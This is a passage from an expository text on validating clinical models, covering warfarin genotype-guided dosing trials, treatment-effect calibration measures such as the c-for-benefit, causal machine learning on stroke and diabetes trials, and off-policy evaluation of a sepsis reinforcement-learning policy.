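*Pharmacogenetics in the Treatment of Cardiovascular Diseases and Its Current Progress* reports that patients in EU-PACT's genotype group reached the target range after an average of 21 days, compared with 29 days for the other patients. GIFT's main outcome combined serious bleeding, clots, death and any INR of 4 or more, and occurred in 10.8 per cent of the genotype group and 14.7 per cent of the comparison group. Most of that difference came from high INR readings. *Effect of genotype guided warfarin dosing on clinical events* (2017) reports an INR of 4 or more in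 56 patients in the genotype group and 77 in the comparison group, but only two and eight cases of major bleeding, respectively.

Kimmel, French and colleagues ran the COAG trial at 18 American centres and reported it in *A Pharmacogenetic versus a Clinical Algorithm for Warfarin Dosing* (2013). They put the pills in capsules so that neither patients nor doctors knew the dose. On average, genotyping made no difference, but it had opposite results in two groups.

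| Patients in COAG | Genotype-guided | Without genes | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (255) | 35.2% | 43.5% | −8.3 points (−15.0 to −2.0) |
| All others (700) | 48.8% | 46.1% | +2.8 points (−1.0 to 6.6) |

Kimmel and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the groups could be due to chance. But they had planned the comparison in advance and expected a difference, because earlier studies had found that these algorithms predict doses less accurately for Black patients.

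### Why the trials disagreed

The mix of patients may explain much of the gap between COAG and GIFT. If the effects in COAG applied everywhere, a trial with 6 per cent Black patients would have an average gain of about 2.1 points (0.94 × 2.8 − 0.06 × 8.3). The gain in GIFT was 3.4 points, which is well within the uncertainty of these estimates.

The same calculation fits EU-PACT badly. The trial had almost no Black patients, so the expected gain is about 2.7 points, but the observed gain was 7.1. A likely reason is that EU-PACT's comparison group got a standard three-day loading regimen, whereas COAG's got doses that already took account of age, body size and other drugs. EU-PACT therefore measured the benefit of the clinical inputs and the genes together. *An Introductory Tutorial on Cardiovascular Pharmacogenetics for Healthcare Providers* also describes the different comparators as a likely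 cause of the disagreement.

Loading doses may also matter. Padmanabhan, du Toit and Dominiczak (2023), in *Cardiovascular precision medicine*, point out that people with two or more of the relevant variants are prone to a rapid rise in INR when they start warfarin. A large first dose makes this worse, so genotyping could prevent more harm in EU-PACT, which used loading doses, than in COAG, which did not. These explanations concern the size of the benefit in mostly white trials. They do not explain why genotype-guided doses did worse for Black patients within COAG, since both racial groups had the same comparator and regimen.

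### Variants the test did not include

The CYP2C9 variants \*2 and \*3 are common in Europeans, but they are not the most common in every population, as Daly, Rettie and colleagues (2017) note in *Pharmacogenomics of CYP2C9*. Four others, \*5, \*6, \*8 and \*11, also slow the enzyme and occur almost exclusively in people of African ancestry. Padmanabhan and colleagues estimate that about 15 per cent of patients of African ancestry carry at least one of these. More than 40 per cent carry the variant rs12777823, which also lowers the dose they need.

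COAG did not test for any of these. A patient with \*8 but neither \*2 nor \*3 would have had a normal result, and the algorithm would have recommended a dose for someone who breaks down warfarin at the usual speed, which is too high for that patient. The trial's results fit this account, since Black patients in the genotype group had an INR above 3 more often than Black patients in the comparison group. Drozda, Wong and colleagues (2015), in *Poor Warfarin Dose Prediction with Pharmacogenetic Algorithms that Exclude Genotypes*, also attribute poor predictions for African Americans to the missing variants.

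This is a concept shift, because patients with identical entries in the algorithm need different doses on average in the two populations. A person with \*8 breaks down warfarin slowly wherever they live, so this shift differs from one caused by a change in blood-test routines or standards of care. The relation between inputs and dose changes only because the algorithm leaves out \*8, whose frequency varies between populations.

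### Why reweighting does not help

When a group is rare in the training data, developers often give its members more weight. Suppose they have records of 1,000 patients from City A and 200 from City B. Of the City A patients, 20 per cent have a slow variant that the laboratory tests for. None of the City B patients have that variant, but 40 per cent have another slow variant that the laboratory does not test for. Patients need 25 mg of warfarin a week if they have either slow variant and 40 mg if they have neither.

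Everyone in city B tests negative, and their average stable dose is 34 mg. People who test negative in city A all need 40 mg. A regression that uses only the test result will recommend a weighted average of 34 mg and 40 mg for anyone who tests negative.

| Training data | Dose after a negative test | Error if the patient needs 40 mg | Error if the patient needs 25 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients weighted equally | 38.8 mg | 3% too low | 55% too high |
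| City B's patients given five times the weight | 36.7 mg | 8% too low | 47% too high |
| City B's patients only | 34 mg | 15% too low | 36% too high |
| Equal weights, both variants tested | 40 or 25 mg | None | None |

Reweighting reduces the overdose but makes the algorithm underdose everyone else who tests negative. It cannot do better because the two kinds of patient in city B have identical records, so any rule must give them the same dose. Researchers usually count a dose as accurate if it is within 20 per cent of the stable dose, and no single dose is that close to both 25 and 40 mg. Collecting ten times as many records from city B would not change this.

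Developers could add the city as an input. The regression would then recommend 34 mg in city B and leave city A's doses unchanged. The warfarin equations similarly include race. Adding such an input can make the average dose right for a group, but the individual errors remain.

Genetic information can also make doses worse. A regression with no genetic input would give all 1,200 patients the overall average of 36.5 mg, which is 11.5 mg too much for a patient in city B with the untested variant. The regression with the genetic test gives this patient 38.8 mg, because a negative result in the training data usually meant that the patient had no slow variant at all.

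Something like this may have happened in COAG, but the explanation is incomplete. Both of the trial's equations adjusted for race, which should have corrected most of the average overdose if the developers had estimated the adjustment well. But they had built the genotype equation on a mostly white population, so the adjustment may have been poor. The true harm may also have been much smaller than 8.3 points, since the interval extends to 2.

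### Latin American patients

A new population does not always bring a concept shift. Steiner and colleagues tested the consortium's equation on 1,734 Latino patients in the United States, Brazil and Colombia, a group almost absent from its training data. The VKORC1 variant that lowers the required dose made up 35 per cent of gene copies in these patients, compared with 51 per cent in the consortium's patients, many of whom were Asian.

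The original equation predicted a dose within 20 per cent of the stable dose for 47.9 per cent of the Latin American patients and 45.8 per cent of the consortium's own patients. When Steiner and colleagues re-estimated the coefficients on Latin American data, the figure for the Latin American patients did not improve; it was 47.0 per cent. We would expect this if the shift was mostly a covariate shift.

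However, the comparison cannot rule out a missing input, because the re-estimated equation had the same inputs as the original and an unmeasured variant would have made both less accurate. Only 17 per cent of the Latin American patients identified as Black, so average accuracy across the whole group could be good even if errors were large for the people who carry African-ancestry variants.

### Current guidance and newer algorithms

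The Clinical Pharmacogenetics Implementation Consortium, which publishes advice on using genetic test results, gives separate instructions for patients of African ancestry. According to Padmanabhan and colleagues, its 2017 guideline requires results for \*5, \*6, \*8 and \*11 before doctors use genotype-guided dosing for these patients, and recommends a further dose reduction for those known to carry rs12777823. Steiner and colleagues report that if the four results are missing, the guideline suggests a dosing equation that does not use genetic data. The American drug label and the Dutch guidance cover only \*2, \*3 and VKORC1.

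Most doctors do not need to choose between these instructions because they do not order the test. *Being precise with anticoagulation to reduce adverse drug reactions* found that the guidelines of the cardiology and thoracic societies do not recommend genetic screening before warfarin. Warfarin has also become less common. Fahmi and colleagues cite a fall from 77 to 12 per cent in its share of American prescriptions for atrial fibrillation, the most common kind of irregular heartbeat. It is still the main drug for people with mechanical heart valves.

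Once the laboratory has tested for the missing variants, adding the results to an existing equation can be simple. Steiner and colleagues entered \*5 and \*6 as if they were \*3, and \*11 as if it were \*2.

Asiimwe and Pirmohamed counted 191 studies that had developed a new dosing algorithm by May 2020, and 46 of those studies had at least 5 per cent Black participants. Algorithms built only on Black patients typically explained 34 per cent of the variation in dose, compared with 51 per cent for those built only on white patients. Training on Black patients was evidently not enough to close the gap, perhaps because many of these algorithms still lacked important genetic variants.

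None of the three large trials measured the African-ancestry variants, so they provide no evidence on whether an algorithm that includes those variants would keep Black patients in range for longer. Better predictions of the stable dose would be encouraging but would not settle the question. COAG's starting equation predicted stable doses about as accurately as the researchers expected from earlier studies, with an average error of 1.3 mg a day, and patients overall still got no benefit from it.

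### Scoring any policy on recorded doses

The consortium made 5,700 patient records public, and they have become a test bed for machine learning. With most medical records, testers have to estimate the value of a policy that doctors did not follow, as with learned treatments for sepsis. The warfarin records contain the stable dose, so a tester can score any dosing rule directly:

policy value = share of patients for whom the recommended dose is within 20% of the stable dose

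Researchers can also use the records to check methods for harder problems. They hide the stable doses, tell a program only whether each dose it tried was acceptable, and then use the stable doses to evaluate its final policy.

More flexible models have performed little better on these data. Steiner and colleagues compared the consortium's equation with a longer linear equation and several nonlinear methods, and all of them predicted a dose within 20 per cent of the stable dose for 45 to 48 per cent of the consortium's patients. This measure excludes patients who never reached a stable dose, who may be the hardest to treat. COAG also showed that predicting the stable dose well does not necessarily improve INR control in the first month.

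### Robust evaluation

A single policy value describes a single population. Robust evaluation instead reports the lowest value the policy would have in any of a stated set of populations:

robust value of π = minimum of V(π, Q) over all populations Q in the set

Here π is the policy and V(π, Q) is its value in population Q. Robust policy learning, the subject of Mandal's paper, means choosing the policy whose minimum value across the populations considered is highest.

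In the two-city example, the rule learned from equally weighted records gives 38.8 mg after a negative test and 25 mg after a positive one. Its dose is within 20 per cent of the right one for everyone in city A and for 60 per cent of patients in city B. Its value is 93 per cent in the training data as a whole. Its robust value is 80 per cent if the tester considers every mix in which up to half the patients come from city B, and 60 per cent if any mix is possible.

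That last figure is the worst case only within the set, where the proportion of patients from each city can change but the proportion of city B's patients with the untested variant stays at 40 per cent. At a hospital where 70 per cent of patients have the variant, the rule would succeed for only 30 per cent.

A tester can choose a broader set by reweighting individual records, each of which includes the patient's stable dose. If any record may count for up to twice its original share, the 80 patients whom the rule overdoses could rise from 6.7 to 13.3 per cent of the population, and the robust value is 87 per cent. This covers some increase in the untested variant even though nobody knows who has it. Covering the hospital where 70 per cent of patients are carriers would require weights more than ten times the original. If the limit is fifteen times, the worst population consists entirely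 of patients whom the rule overdoses, and the robust value is zero. Every other rule that fails at least one patient in 15 also scores zero, so the measure cannot help to choose between them.

Reweighting also cannot add a kind of patient who is missing from the records. If the developers had collected data only in city A, the rule would have been right for every patient in the records, and its robust value would have been 100 per cent under any weights.

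### Invariant policy learning

Another approach, invariant policy learning, uses records from several places and keeps only a set of inputs whose relation to the outcome of each action is the same in all of them. In the antipsychotic example, it would drop blood sugar as a predictor of remission if the data included trials with different blood-test routines.

In the two cities, the method would find no stable relation between the recorded inputs and the dose. People who test negative need 40 mg on average in city A and 34 mg in city B. If the test is ignored, the averages still differ, at 37 and 34 mg. The developers can learn from this failure that the recorded inputs do not account for the difference between the cities. Once the laboratory tests for both variants, people with neither need 40 mg in both cities, and the relation is stable.

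An invariant policy may be less accurate in a familiar population, because it leaves out inputs that work well there. Finding one also requires training data from places that differ in the relevant way. Records from ten cities like city A would make the original genetic test look stable.

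## Predicting who benefits from a treatment

For most treatments, unlike warfarin, the data don't show which choice was right for each patient. A treatment-effect model predicts a difference in outcomes that nobody can observe in any one person, so testing it requires methods that a risk model does not need.

### One calibrated forecast, two opposite effects

Nyberg and colleagues construct an example in which a perfectly calibrated forecast is compatible with a helpful treatment and with a harmful one. Each patient has a health score X, a treatment dose A and a later outcome Y, where higher is better. It helps to think of A as the distance from a standard dose, so that −1 means one unit below standard. The outcome is

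Y = X + E × A + random noise

where E is the effect of one extra unit. Past doses varied at random around an average. The example has two possible worlds.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average past dose | 1 | −1 |
| Effect of one extra unit (E) | +1 | −1 |
| Average past outcome for a patient with score X | X + 1 | X + 1 |
| Outcome for a patient with X = 1 at dose 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Outcome for the same patient at dose 1 | 2 | 0 |

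Doctors in World 1 usually gave more than the standard dose, and the extra helped, while doctors in World 2 usually gave less, and the reduction helped. Outcomes vary by the same amount around the average in both worlds, so the records of X and Y look identical no matter how many patients they cover. A model that predicts X + 1 is perfectly calibrated in both worlds, but increasing the dose from 0 to 1 raises the outcome by one point in World 1 and lowers it by one point in World 2.

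A forecast like this can make a careful doctor's decision worse. Suppose World 1 is the real one. The doctor expects an extra unit to help by about one point, but wrongly believes that past doses averaged −1. For a patient with a score of 1, the model predicts an outcome of 2. The doctor reasons that past treatment must have added a point, and that a dose of −1 could add a point only if the drug is harmful. So she chooses dose 0, and the patient's expected outcome is 1. Without the forecast, she would have chosen the correct dose, and the expected outcome would have been 2.

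Telling her the true average dose would correct the mistake. An analyst who knew each patient's dose could also tell the two worlds apart, because among patients with the same score, those with higher doses did better in World 1 and worse in World 2.

### Calibration for benefit

A treatment-effect model has calibration for benefit if, among people with a predicted effect of z, the average true effect is z. This corresponds to moderate calibration for a risk model. When the outcome is harmful and the effect is the reduction in risk, Sadatsafavi, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects*, write the condition for a randomised trial as

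event rate in controls with prediction z − event rate in treated patients with prediction z = z

Randomisation makes this comparison fair. The prediction depends only on facts recorded before treatment, so among patients with similar predictions, who got the drug was still random.

Suppose a tester divides the 6,000 patients in a trial into three groups by predicted benefit. Each group has 1,000 treated patients and 1,000 controls.

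| Predicted reduction in risk | Events, controls | Events, treated | Observed reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 100 | 70 | 3 points (0.6 to 5.4) |
| 4 points | 150 | 110 | 4 points (1.1 to 6.9) |
| 8 points | 200 | 150 | 5 points (1.7 to 8.3) |

The average prediction is right, at 4 points, but the predictions are much too spread out. If side effects make the drug worthwhile only for a reduction of at least 2 points, a doctor who follows the model will withhold it from the first group, whose reduction would have been 3 points. The intervals are wide even with 2,000 patients in each group, and the 8-point prediction is just inside its interval.

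A model that is well calibrated for risk can still be poorly calibrated for benefit. In *Performance metrics for models designed to predict treatment effect*, Maas, Kent and colleagues (2023) simulated a trial of 3,600 patients with 12 risk factors, six of which changed the treatment's effect. A model that allowed all 12 to change it predicted risks reasonably well but effects poorly. This is partly because the predicted benefit is the difference between two predicted risks, and their errors can add up. If a patient's true risks are 20 per cent without treatment and 18 per cent with it, and a model predicts 21 and 17, each risk is wrong by one percentage point, but the predicted benefit is four points instead of two.

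A model can be calibrated for benefit without being useful. For example, one that predicts the trial's average effect for every patient is calibrated for benefit in that trial, but it cannot help a doctor choose between patients.

### The c-for-benefit

Van Klaveren and colleagues proposed the c-for-benefit in 2018 to measure whether a model ranks patients correctly by benefit. It adapts the AUROC to treatment benefit, which nobody can observe directly in one person. The tester pairs each treated patient with a control who has a similar predicted benefit, and regards the two as one person seen under both treatments. The pair scores +1 if only the control had the bad outcome, −1 if only the treated patient had it, and 0 if their outcomes were the same.

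| Pair | Predicted benefit | Control | Treated patient | Observed benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 point | Lived | Died | −1 |
| B | 3 points | Died | Died | 0 |
| C | 6 points | Died | Lived | +1 |
| D | 9 points | Lived | Lived | 0 |

The tester then compares the pairs with each other. B and D have the same observed benefit, so that comparison is uninformative. In four of the other five comparisons, all except C and D, the pair with the greater observed benefit also had the greater predicted benefit. The c-for-benefit is therefore 0.8, where 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

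In real data, even a perfect model has a c-for-benefit far below 1. Suppose that half of a trial's patients have a 20 per cent risk of death with or without the drug, and that the drug cuts the other half's risk from 30 to 10 per cent. A model that predicted every patient's true effect exactly would score only about 0.59, because most differences in outcome within pairs are due to chance. When Maas and colleagues simulated outcomes for a diabetes prevention trial, the model that generated the outcomes scored 0.639, although average effects ranged from slight harm in one group of patients to a 36-percentage-point reduction in risk in another.

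The pairing causes a second problem, which Hoogland, Efthimiou and colleagues (2022) analyse in *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions*. Two patients can have the same predicted benefit but very different risks. If a frail treated patient dies and a fit control survives, the pair counts as evidence of harm even if the drug had no effect. This extra noise pulls the c-for-benefit towards 0.5. Matching patients on their characteristics would avoid the problem if the matches were exact, but exact matches are rare when a model has many inputs. One-to-one pairing also discards patients if the two arms differ in size.

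Maas and colleagues match patients on characteristics and also change how each pair's benefit is predicted, subtracting the treated patient's predicted risk with treatment from the control's predicted risk without it. This accounts for differences between the two patients, but it also lets a model score higher by predicting who was frail. In Hoogland and colleagues' simulations, the original measure was slightly too low and this version was too high.

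### Replacing the pairs with a model

Hoogland and colleagues propose measures that need no pairs. The tester first fits a new outcome model to the validation trial and uses it to estimate each patient's risk with and without treatment. From these estimates the tester can calculate, for any two patients, the probability that the first benefits more than the second. The model-based c-for-benefit is

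sum of these probabilities where the tested model ranks the first patient higher ÷ sum over all comparisons

with ties counting as half. For calibration, the tester takes the estimated risk without treatment as given and fits this equation to the treated patients:

log odds(outcome) = log odds(risk without treatment) + a + b × predicted effect on the log odds

The full method also uses the control patients, in a mirrored version of the same equation. As with the intercept and slope for risk, a should be 0 and b should be 1, and a b below 1 means the predicted effects are too spread out. Both measures depend on the new outcome model, so they can mislead if that model is wrong.

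In simulated validation samples of 1,000 patients, the model-based c-for-benefit had a typical error of 0.022 to 0.025, compared with 0.023 to 0.029 for the original version. In internal validation, bootstrap corrections reduced the optimism in the scores but made them so variable that their total error was usually no smaller. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that testing a treatment-effect model accurately requires independent data.

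Their real example shows that good outcome predictions reveal little about predicted treatment effects. They fitted three models to a trial of alteplase, a clot-dissolving drug, in 3,035 stroke patients. The models predicted death or dependency almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.83, and ranked patients by risk in nearly the same order, but their predicted treatment effects were very different. One model assumed that alteplase changed everyone's odds by the same factor, while the other two allowed the effect to vary. For these two, the corrected values of b ranged from 0.38 to 0.90, depending on the model and the method of correction. None of the three models produced treatment recommendations significantly better than treating everyone or no one.

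### A test based on running totals

A tester who divides patients into groups has to choose the boundaries, and different choices can give different results. Sadatsafavi and colleagues developed a test that doesn't need groups, for randomised trials with yes-or-no outcomes.

1. Sort the patients from the smallest predicted benefit to the largest.
2. After each patient, estimate how many events treating everyone so far would prevent. This is the number of patients so far, multiplied by the difference in event rates between the arms.
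3. Subtract the sum of the predicted benefits up to that point.
4. Plot this running difference.

If the model is calibrated for benefit, the plotted line wanders around zero like a random walk. The test combines the p-values from two checks. The first is whether the line ends too far from zero, which would mean that the average prediction is wrong. The second is whether the line strays too far from a straight line between its start and end, which would mean that the error changes with the size of the prediction.

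In the three-group example, the difference rises to 60 events after the first group, stays there through the second and returns to zero at the end. The average prediction is right, so the problem shows only in this temporary rise. A rise of 60 events is about 1.15 standard deviations of the final total, below the roughly 1.36 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. A trial of 6,000 patients would therefore often fail to detect predictions that are four times too spread out.

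Sadatsafavi and colleagues tried the test on GUSTO-I, a trial that compared two clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. They built one model on 13,342 patients from outside the United States and another on a random tenth of them, and tested both on American patients. The outcome was death within 30 days.

| Model built on | Combined p-value, 17,168 test patients | Combined p-value, a tenth of the test patients |
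|---|---|---|
| 13,342 patients | 0.06 | Above 0.99 |
| A tenth of them | Below 0.001 | 0.14 |

The figures come from the version of the test that does not rely on predicted risks, but the other version gave similar results. The model built on the small sample overestimated the average benefit by nearly 2 percentage points, compared with an observed benefit of 1.2 points. The benefit among its training patients happened to be 3.7 points. The test clearly detected this error in the full validation sample, but the same model passed when the test used a tenth of the patients. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence of calibration unless the trial is very large.

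### Aspirin in two stroke trials

*Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, a January 2025 preprint by Chen, Aebersold and colleagues, tested such models on two of the largest trials in stroke medicine. The International Stroke Trial (IST) had 19,435 patients in 467 hospitals, and the Chinese Acute Stroke Trial (CAST) had 21,106 patients in 413 hospitals, of whom 20,614 remained after data cleaning. Both trials randomised patients to early aspirin or no aspirin. They shared 16 inputs recorded at the start, including age, blood pressure, level of consciousness and eight kinds of neurological deficit.

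The team compared 17 methods. Twelve were metalearners, which estimate the treatment effect using ordinary prediction models. The simplest kind, the T-learner, fits one model to treated patients and another to controls, then takes the difference between their predictions. An S-learner fits a single model with treatment as an input. Three methods were based on decision trees, including the causal forest, which chooses splits that separate patients with different treatment effects. The last two were neural networks.

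For the test within IST, the team trained each method on a random two thirds of the patients and tested it on the rest. The outcome was death or dependency at six months. The table gives six of the 17 results. The pseudo R² compares a model's predicted effects with a single average effect for everyone. A perfect model scores 1, and a score below 0 means the model predicted worse than the average did.

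| Method | c-for-benefit, training | c-for-benefit, test | Pseudo R², training | Pseudo R², test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-learner, random forest | 0.972 | 0.491 | 0.245 | −5.855 |
| T-learner, logistic regression | 0.541 | 0.502 | 0.685 | −1.701 |
| Causal forest | 0.593 | 0.507 | 0.083 | 0.053 |
| X-learner, Bayesian trees | 0.551 | 0.522 | 0.430 | 0.426 |
| Bayesian causal forest | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.062 | −0.014 |
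| GANITE (neural network) | 0.519 | 0.512 | −0.647 | −1.870 |

On test patients, the c-for-benefit was between 0.491 and 0.524 for all 17 methods, and the pseudo R² was negative for 14 of the 16 methods that had one. In the training data, patients did worse with aspirin where the logistic T-learner predicted harm and better where it predicted benefit. Neither pattern held among the test patients, even though the same simple model predicted outcomes well.

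Chen and colleagues found the same gap between training and test results within CAST, in the two trials combined, and when they trained on either trial and tested on the other. They conclude that none of the methods validated reliably, and that applying them blindly to individual patients may do harm. The tests across trials add little to this conclusion. The trials differed in aspirin dose and in length of treatment and follow-up, but the models already fail on new patients from their own trial, so distribution shift cannot be the main problem.

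Chen and colleagues treat c-for-benefit values closer to 1 as better, but no model could have scored near 1 in these data. They also report a model-based version of the measure, which hardly changed between training and test patients for most methods. For the random-forest T-learner, it was 0.616 on test patients, although the ordinary c-for-benefit was below chance. This would be expected if the benefit probabilities came from the model being tested instead of a new one, because the measure would then give the score that the model would get if it were correct.

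The failure may also reflect aspirin's small average effect more than the methods. In the original IST report of 1997, 62.2 per cent of patients on aspirin were dead or dependent at six months, compared with 63.5 per cent of those not on aspirin. If Chen and colleagues' roughly 6,100 test patients are divided into five groups by predicted benefit, the estimated effect in each group has a margin of error of about 5.4 points either way, four times the average benefit. The team repeated the random split up to 1,000 times, but this does not make the trial larger. Real differences of a point or two between groups would have been almost impossible to detect.

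In the same preprint's simulations of 20,000 patients whose treatment effects varied, logistic regression recovered the effects when its equation had the right form, but causal forests and random forests still did badly. Every method failed when the models had only inputs that were unrelated to the effect. The stroke results could therefore mean that aspirin's benefit is much the same for everyone, or that it depends on something the trials did not record. In either case, doctors have no reason to use these models' predictions instead of the average result.

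### Choosing between two diabetes drugs

A comparison of two drug classes for type 2 diabetes had a better result. SGLT2 inhibitors make the kidneys pass more sugar into the urine, and DPP-4 inhibitors help the body release insulin after meals. In *Comparison of causal forest and regression-based approaches to evaluate treatment effect heterogeneity*, Venkatasubramaniam and colleagues (2023) used data from 1,428 participants in two randomised trials to build models that predict which drug would do more to lower a patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over about three months. They then tested the predictions on 18,741 patients in a British primary-care database.

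The test grouped patients by predicted benefit and compared SGLT2 inhibitors with DPP-4 inhibitors within each group. A penalised regression was well calibrated, a causal forest less so. The regression predicted that about 4 per cent of patients would gain more than 10 mmol/mol from an SGLT2 inhibitor instead of a DPP-4 inhibitor. The observed difference in that group was about 11 mmol/mol.

| | Aspirin after a stroke (IST) | Diabetes drugs |
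|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Dead or dependent, yes or no | HbA1c, on a continuous scale |
| Training patients | About 12,200 | 1,428 |
| Test patients | About 6,100 | 18,741 |
| Who chose the treatment in the test data | Chance | Doctors |

The size of the training sample cannot explain the difference, since the diabetes models were trained on far fewer patients. The type of outcome probably matters more. Hoogland and colleagues point out that a continuous outcome is much less noisy than a yes-or-no one. Suppose that changes in HbA1c vary between patients with a standard deviation of 12 mmol/mol. With 300 patients on each drug, the estimated difference between the drugs has a margin of error of about 2 mmol/mol, small next to a benefit of 11. With 300 stroke patients in each arm, the margin is nearly 8 percentage points. Reducing it to 1.3 points, the average benefit of aspirin, would take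 about 10,600 patients per arm in every group.

The diabetes researchers also had a likely reason for the effect to vary. An SGLT2 inhibitor works through the kidneys, so it lowers blood sugar less in people whose kidneys work poorly, and doctors routinely measure kidney function. The stroke trials may not have recorded anything that changes aspirin's effect as strongly.

Unlike in the stroke test, doctors chose each patient's drug in the diabetes test, and Chen and colleagues object that studies of this kind are open to unmeasured confounding. If doctors gave SGLT2 inhibitors to patients who would have improved more anyway, the observed benefits would be too high. The differences between groups would be unaffected only if this error were the same size in every group, which nothing guarantees. The outcome, HbA1c, is also less important than the one in the stroke trials, and a patient may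 reasonably prefer a drug that lowers it less but does more to prevent heart failure.

### Models closer to clinical use

Cardiologists have long used the GRACE score to estimate the risk of death in patients with acute coronary syndromes, which include heart attacks. Wenzl and colleagues published version 3.0 in October 2025, in a development and validation study covering ten countries. The new version adds a treatment-effect model for patients whose heart tracing lacks the pattern of a completely blocked artery. The model predicts how much a patient would gain from early invasive management, in which doctors quickly examine the coronary arteries through a catheter and reopen any that need it. According to Sadatsafavi and colleagues, the developers built this model on data from VERDICT, a randomised trial.

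Patient registries can show whether predicted risks of death remain accurate from one country to another. They are much less reliable for checking predicted benefit, because doctors decide how soon to intervene partly by how ill the patient looks. The most direct evidence on predicted benefit would come from a second randomised trial of early intervention that compared its arms among patients with similar predictions. The trial would need to be large because death is a yes-or-no outcome.

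Developers can apply the same treatment effect to all patients instead of estimating a separate effect for each kind of patient. ACCEPT, a model for people with obstructive lung disease, predicts the risk of an exacerbation, a sudden worsening of symptoms. To estimate the benefit of the antibiotic azithromycin, its users apply a constant effect from randomised trials to each patient's predicted risk. The statin threshold also assumes a constant effect. This method is less prone to the sampling error that spoiled the smaller GUSTO-I model, because it takes the average effect from whole trials.

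The assumption can still be wrong. To check it, Sadatsafavi and colleagues suggest sorting a trial's patients by predicted risk instead of predicted benefit and plotting the same running difference. If azithromycin worked less well in high-risk patients than the constant implies, the line would turn downwards as they entered the total. Such a model also cannot identify patients whom the drug would harm, because it assumes a constant reduction in risk and so predicts at least some benefit for everyone.

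## Learned treatment policies for sepsis, judged from past records

The Epic alert identifies patients who may have sepsis but does not recommend a treatment. In intensive care, doctors treat severe sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, and they adjust both for days. Researchers have used hospital records to learn policies for these decisions. Unlike the warfarin data, these records do not show which treatment was right. A tester therefore has to estimate how many patients would have survived under the policy from the outcomes of doctors' own decisions. Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation.

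### The AI Clinician

Much of this work started from the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They used reinforcement learning, in which a program looks for the sequence of actions with the highest total reward. Such programs usually learn by experimenting, but this one learned only from past records.

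1. They took 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston teaching hospital, and divided up to 72 hours of each into four-hour steps.
2. They sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar patients, called states, using 48 variables such as vital signs and laboratory results.
3. They divided fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels each, including zero, which gives 25 possible actions.
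4. They counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each action, and ignored transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
5. They set a reward of +100 for surviving 90 days and −100 for dying, and discounted it by 1 per cent for each step of delay.
6. For every state, they calculated which action led to the highest expected reward.

The team repeated this 500 times with different groupings, using 80 per cent of the admissions, and chose the policy with the best cautious estimate on the other 20 per cent. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive-care units, with death in hospital as the outcome. The median estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the AI Clinician, which recommended less fluid and more vasopressor. Patients had received vasopressors 17 per cent of the time and would have received them 30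 per cent under the policy.

These values can be converted to death rates. If records last about 14 steps, the average in the team's data, and a share m of patients die, the value is about 88 × (1 − 2m). The doctors' value of 56.9 implies that 18 per cent of patients died, close to the actual 16.4 per cent. The policy's 84.5 implies that only 2 per cent would have died. Komorowski and colleagues do not claim such an effect, and note that attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years. Preventing nearly nine tenths of deaths by adjusting two existing treatments is implausible enough to cast doubt on the estimate.

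They also found that deaths were least common among patients whose doses matched the recommendations. But the policy's recommendation will often match a doctor's decision to give no vasopressor to a patient with mild sepsis, who would probably survive anyway.

### Weighting past records

Suppose that 1,000 patients each face a single choice between a low and a high dose of a vasopressor, and that the high dose prevents a fifth of deaths.

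| | Mild sepsis | Severe sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 |
| Given the low dose | 400, of whom 40 died | 100, of whom 50 died |
| Given the high dose | 100, of whom 8 died | 400, of whom 160 died |

In total, 258 patients died. A tester wants to know how many would have died if everyone had received the high dose. Only 20 per cent of mild patients received it, so each of those patients counts as five. Among severe patients, 80 per cent received it, so each of those counts as 1.25. The weighted number of deaths among patients who received the high dose is 5 × 8 + 1.25 × 160 = 240, or 24 per cent, which is correct.

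This method is importance sampling. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain how it extends to a series of decisions in sepsis. (Three of the AI Clinician's developers were among the co-authors.) The weight of a patient's record is a product over all the steps:

w = product of [chance that the policy takes the recorded action ÷ chance that doctors take it]

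estimated value = sum of (w × outcome) ÷ number of records

If the policy always recommends the same action in a given state, a record gets zero weight once the doctor takes a different one.

### Ten decisions in a row

Suppose doctors choose the policy's action half the time at each of ten steps, independently of their choices at the other steps. The chance that a record matches throughout is 1 in 1,024, so about 10 of 10,000 records will match, each with a weight of 1,024. If 8 of those 10 patients survived, the estimated survival rate is 82 per cent. If 12 records had matched by chance and all 12 patients had survived, the estimate would have been 123 per cent.

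Weighted importance sampling avoids impossible results by dividing by the total weight:

weighted estimate = sum of (w × outcome) ÷ sum of w

This gives 80 per cent in the first case and 100 per cent in the second. The weighted estimate is biased in small samples, although the bias shrinks as the number of records grows. It still depends on a handful of patients, and eight survivors out of ten are compatible with a true survival rate from about 44 to 97 per cent.

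The effective sample size measures how much information the weights leave:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² ÷ sum of w²

The effective sample size is 10 if ten weights are equal and the rest are zero. In the single-dose example, 500 patients got the high dose, but the effective sample size is 320 because the 100 mild patients account for half the total weight.

Komorowski and colleagues softened their policy for testing, so that it took the recommended action 99 per cent of the time and some other action 1 per cent of the time. Every record then gets some weight, but this adds little information. In the ten-step example with two possible actions, each departure from the recommended action divides a record's weight by 99, and the effective sample size rises only from about 10 to about 12.

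The problem is probably severe for the AI Clinician. Doctors gave roughly the recommended amount of fluid only 36 per cent of the time. If agreement at each step were independent, fewer than one of the 79,073 test patients would match the recommendations for 14 steps, even ignoring vasopressors. Doctors tend to continue the same treatment from one step to the next, so more patients will have matched, but they are unlikely to be typical.

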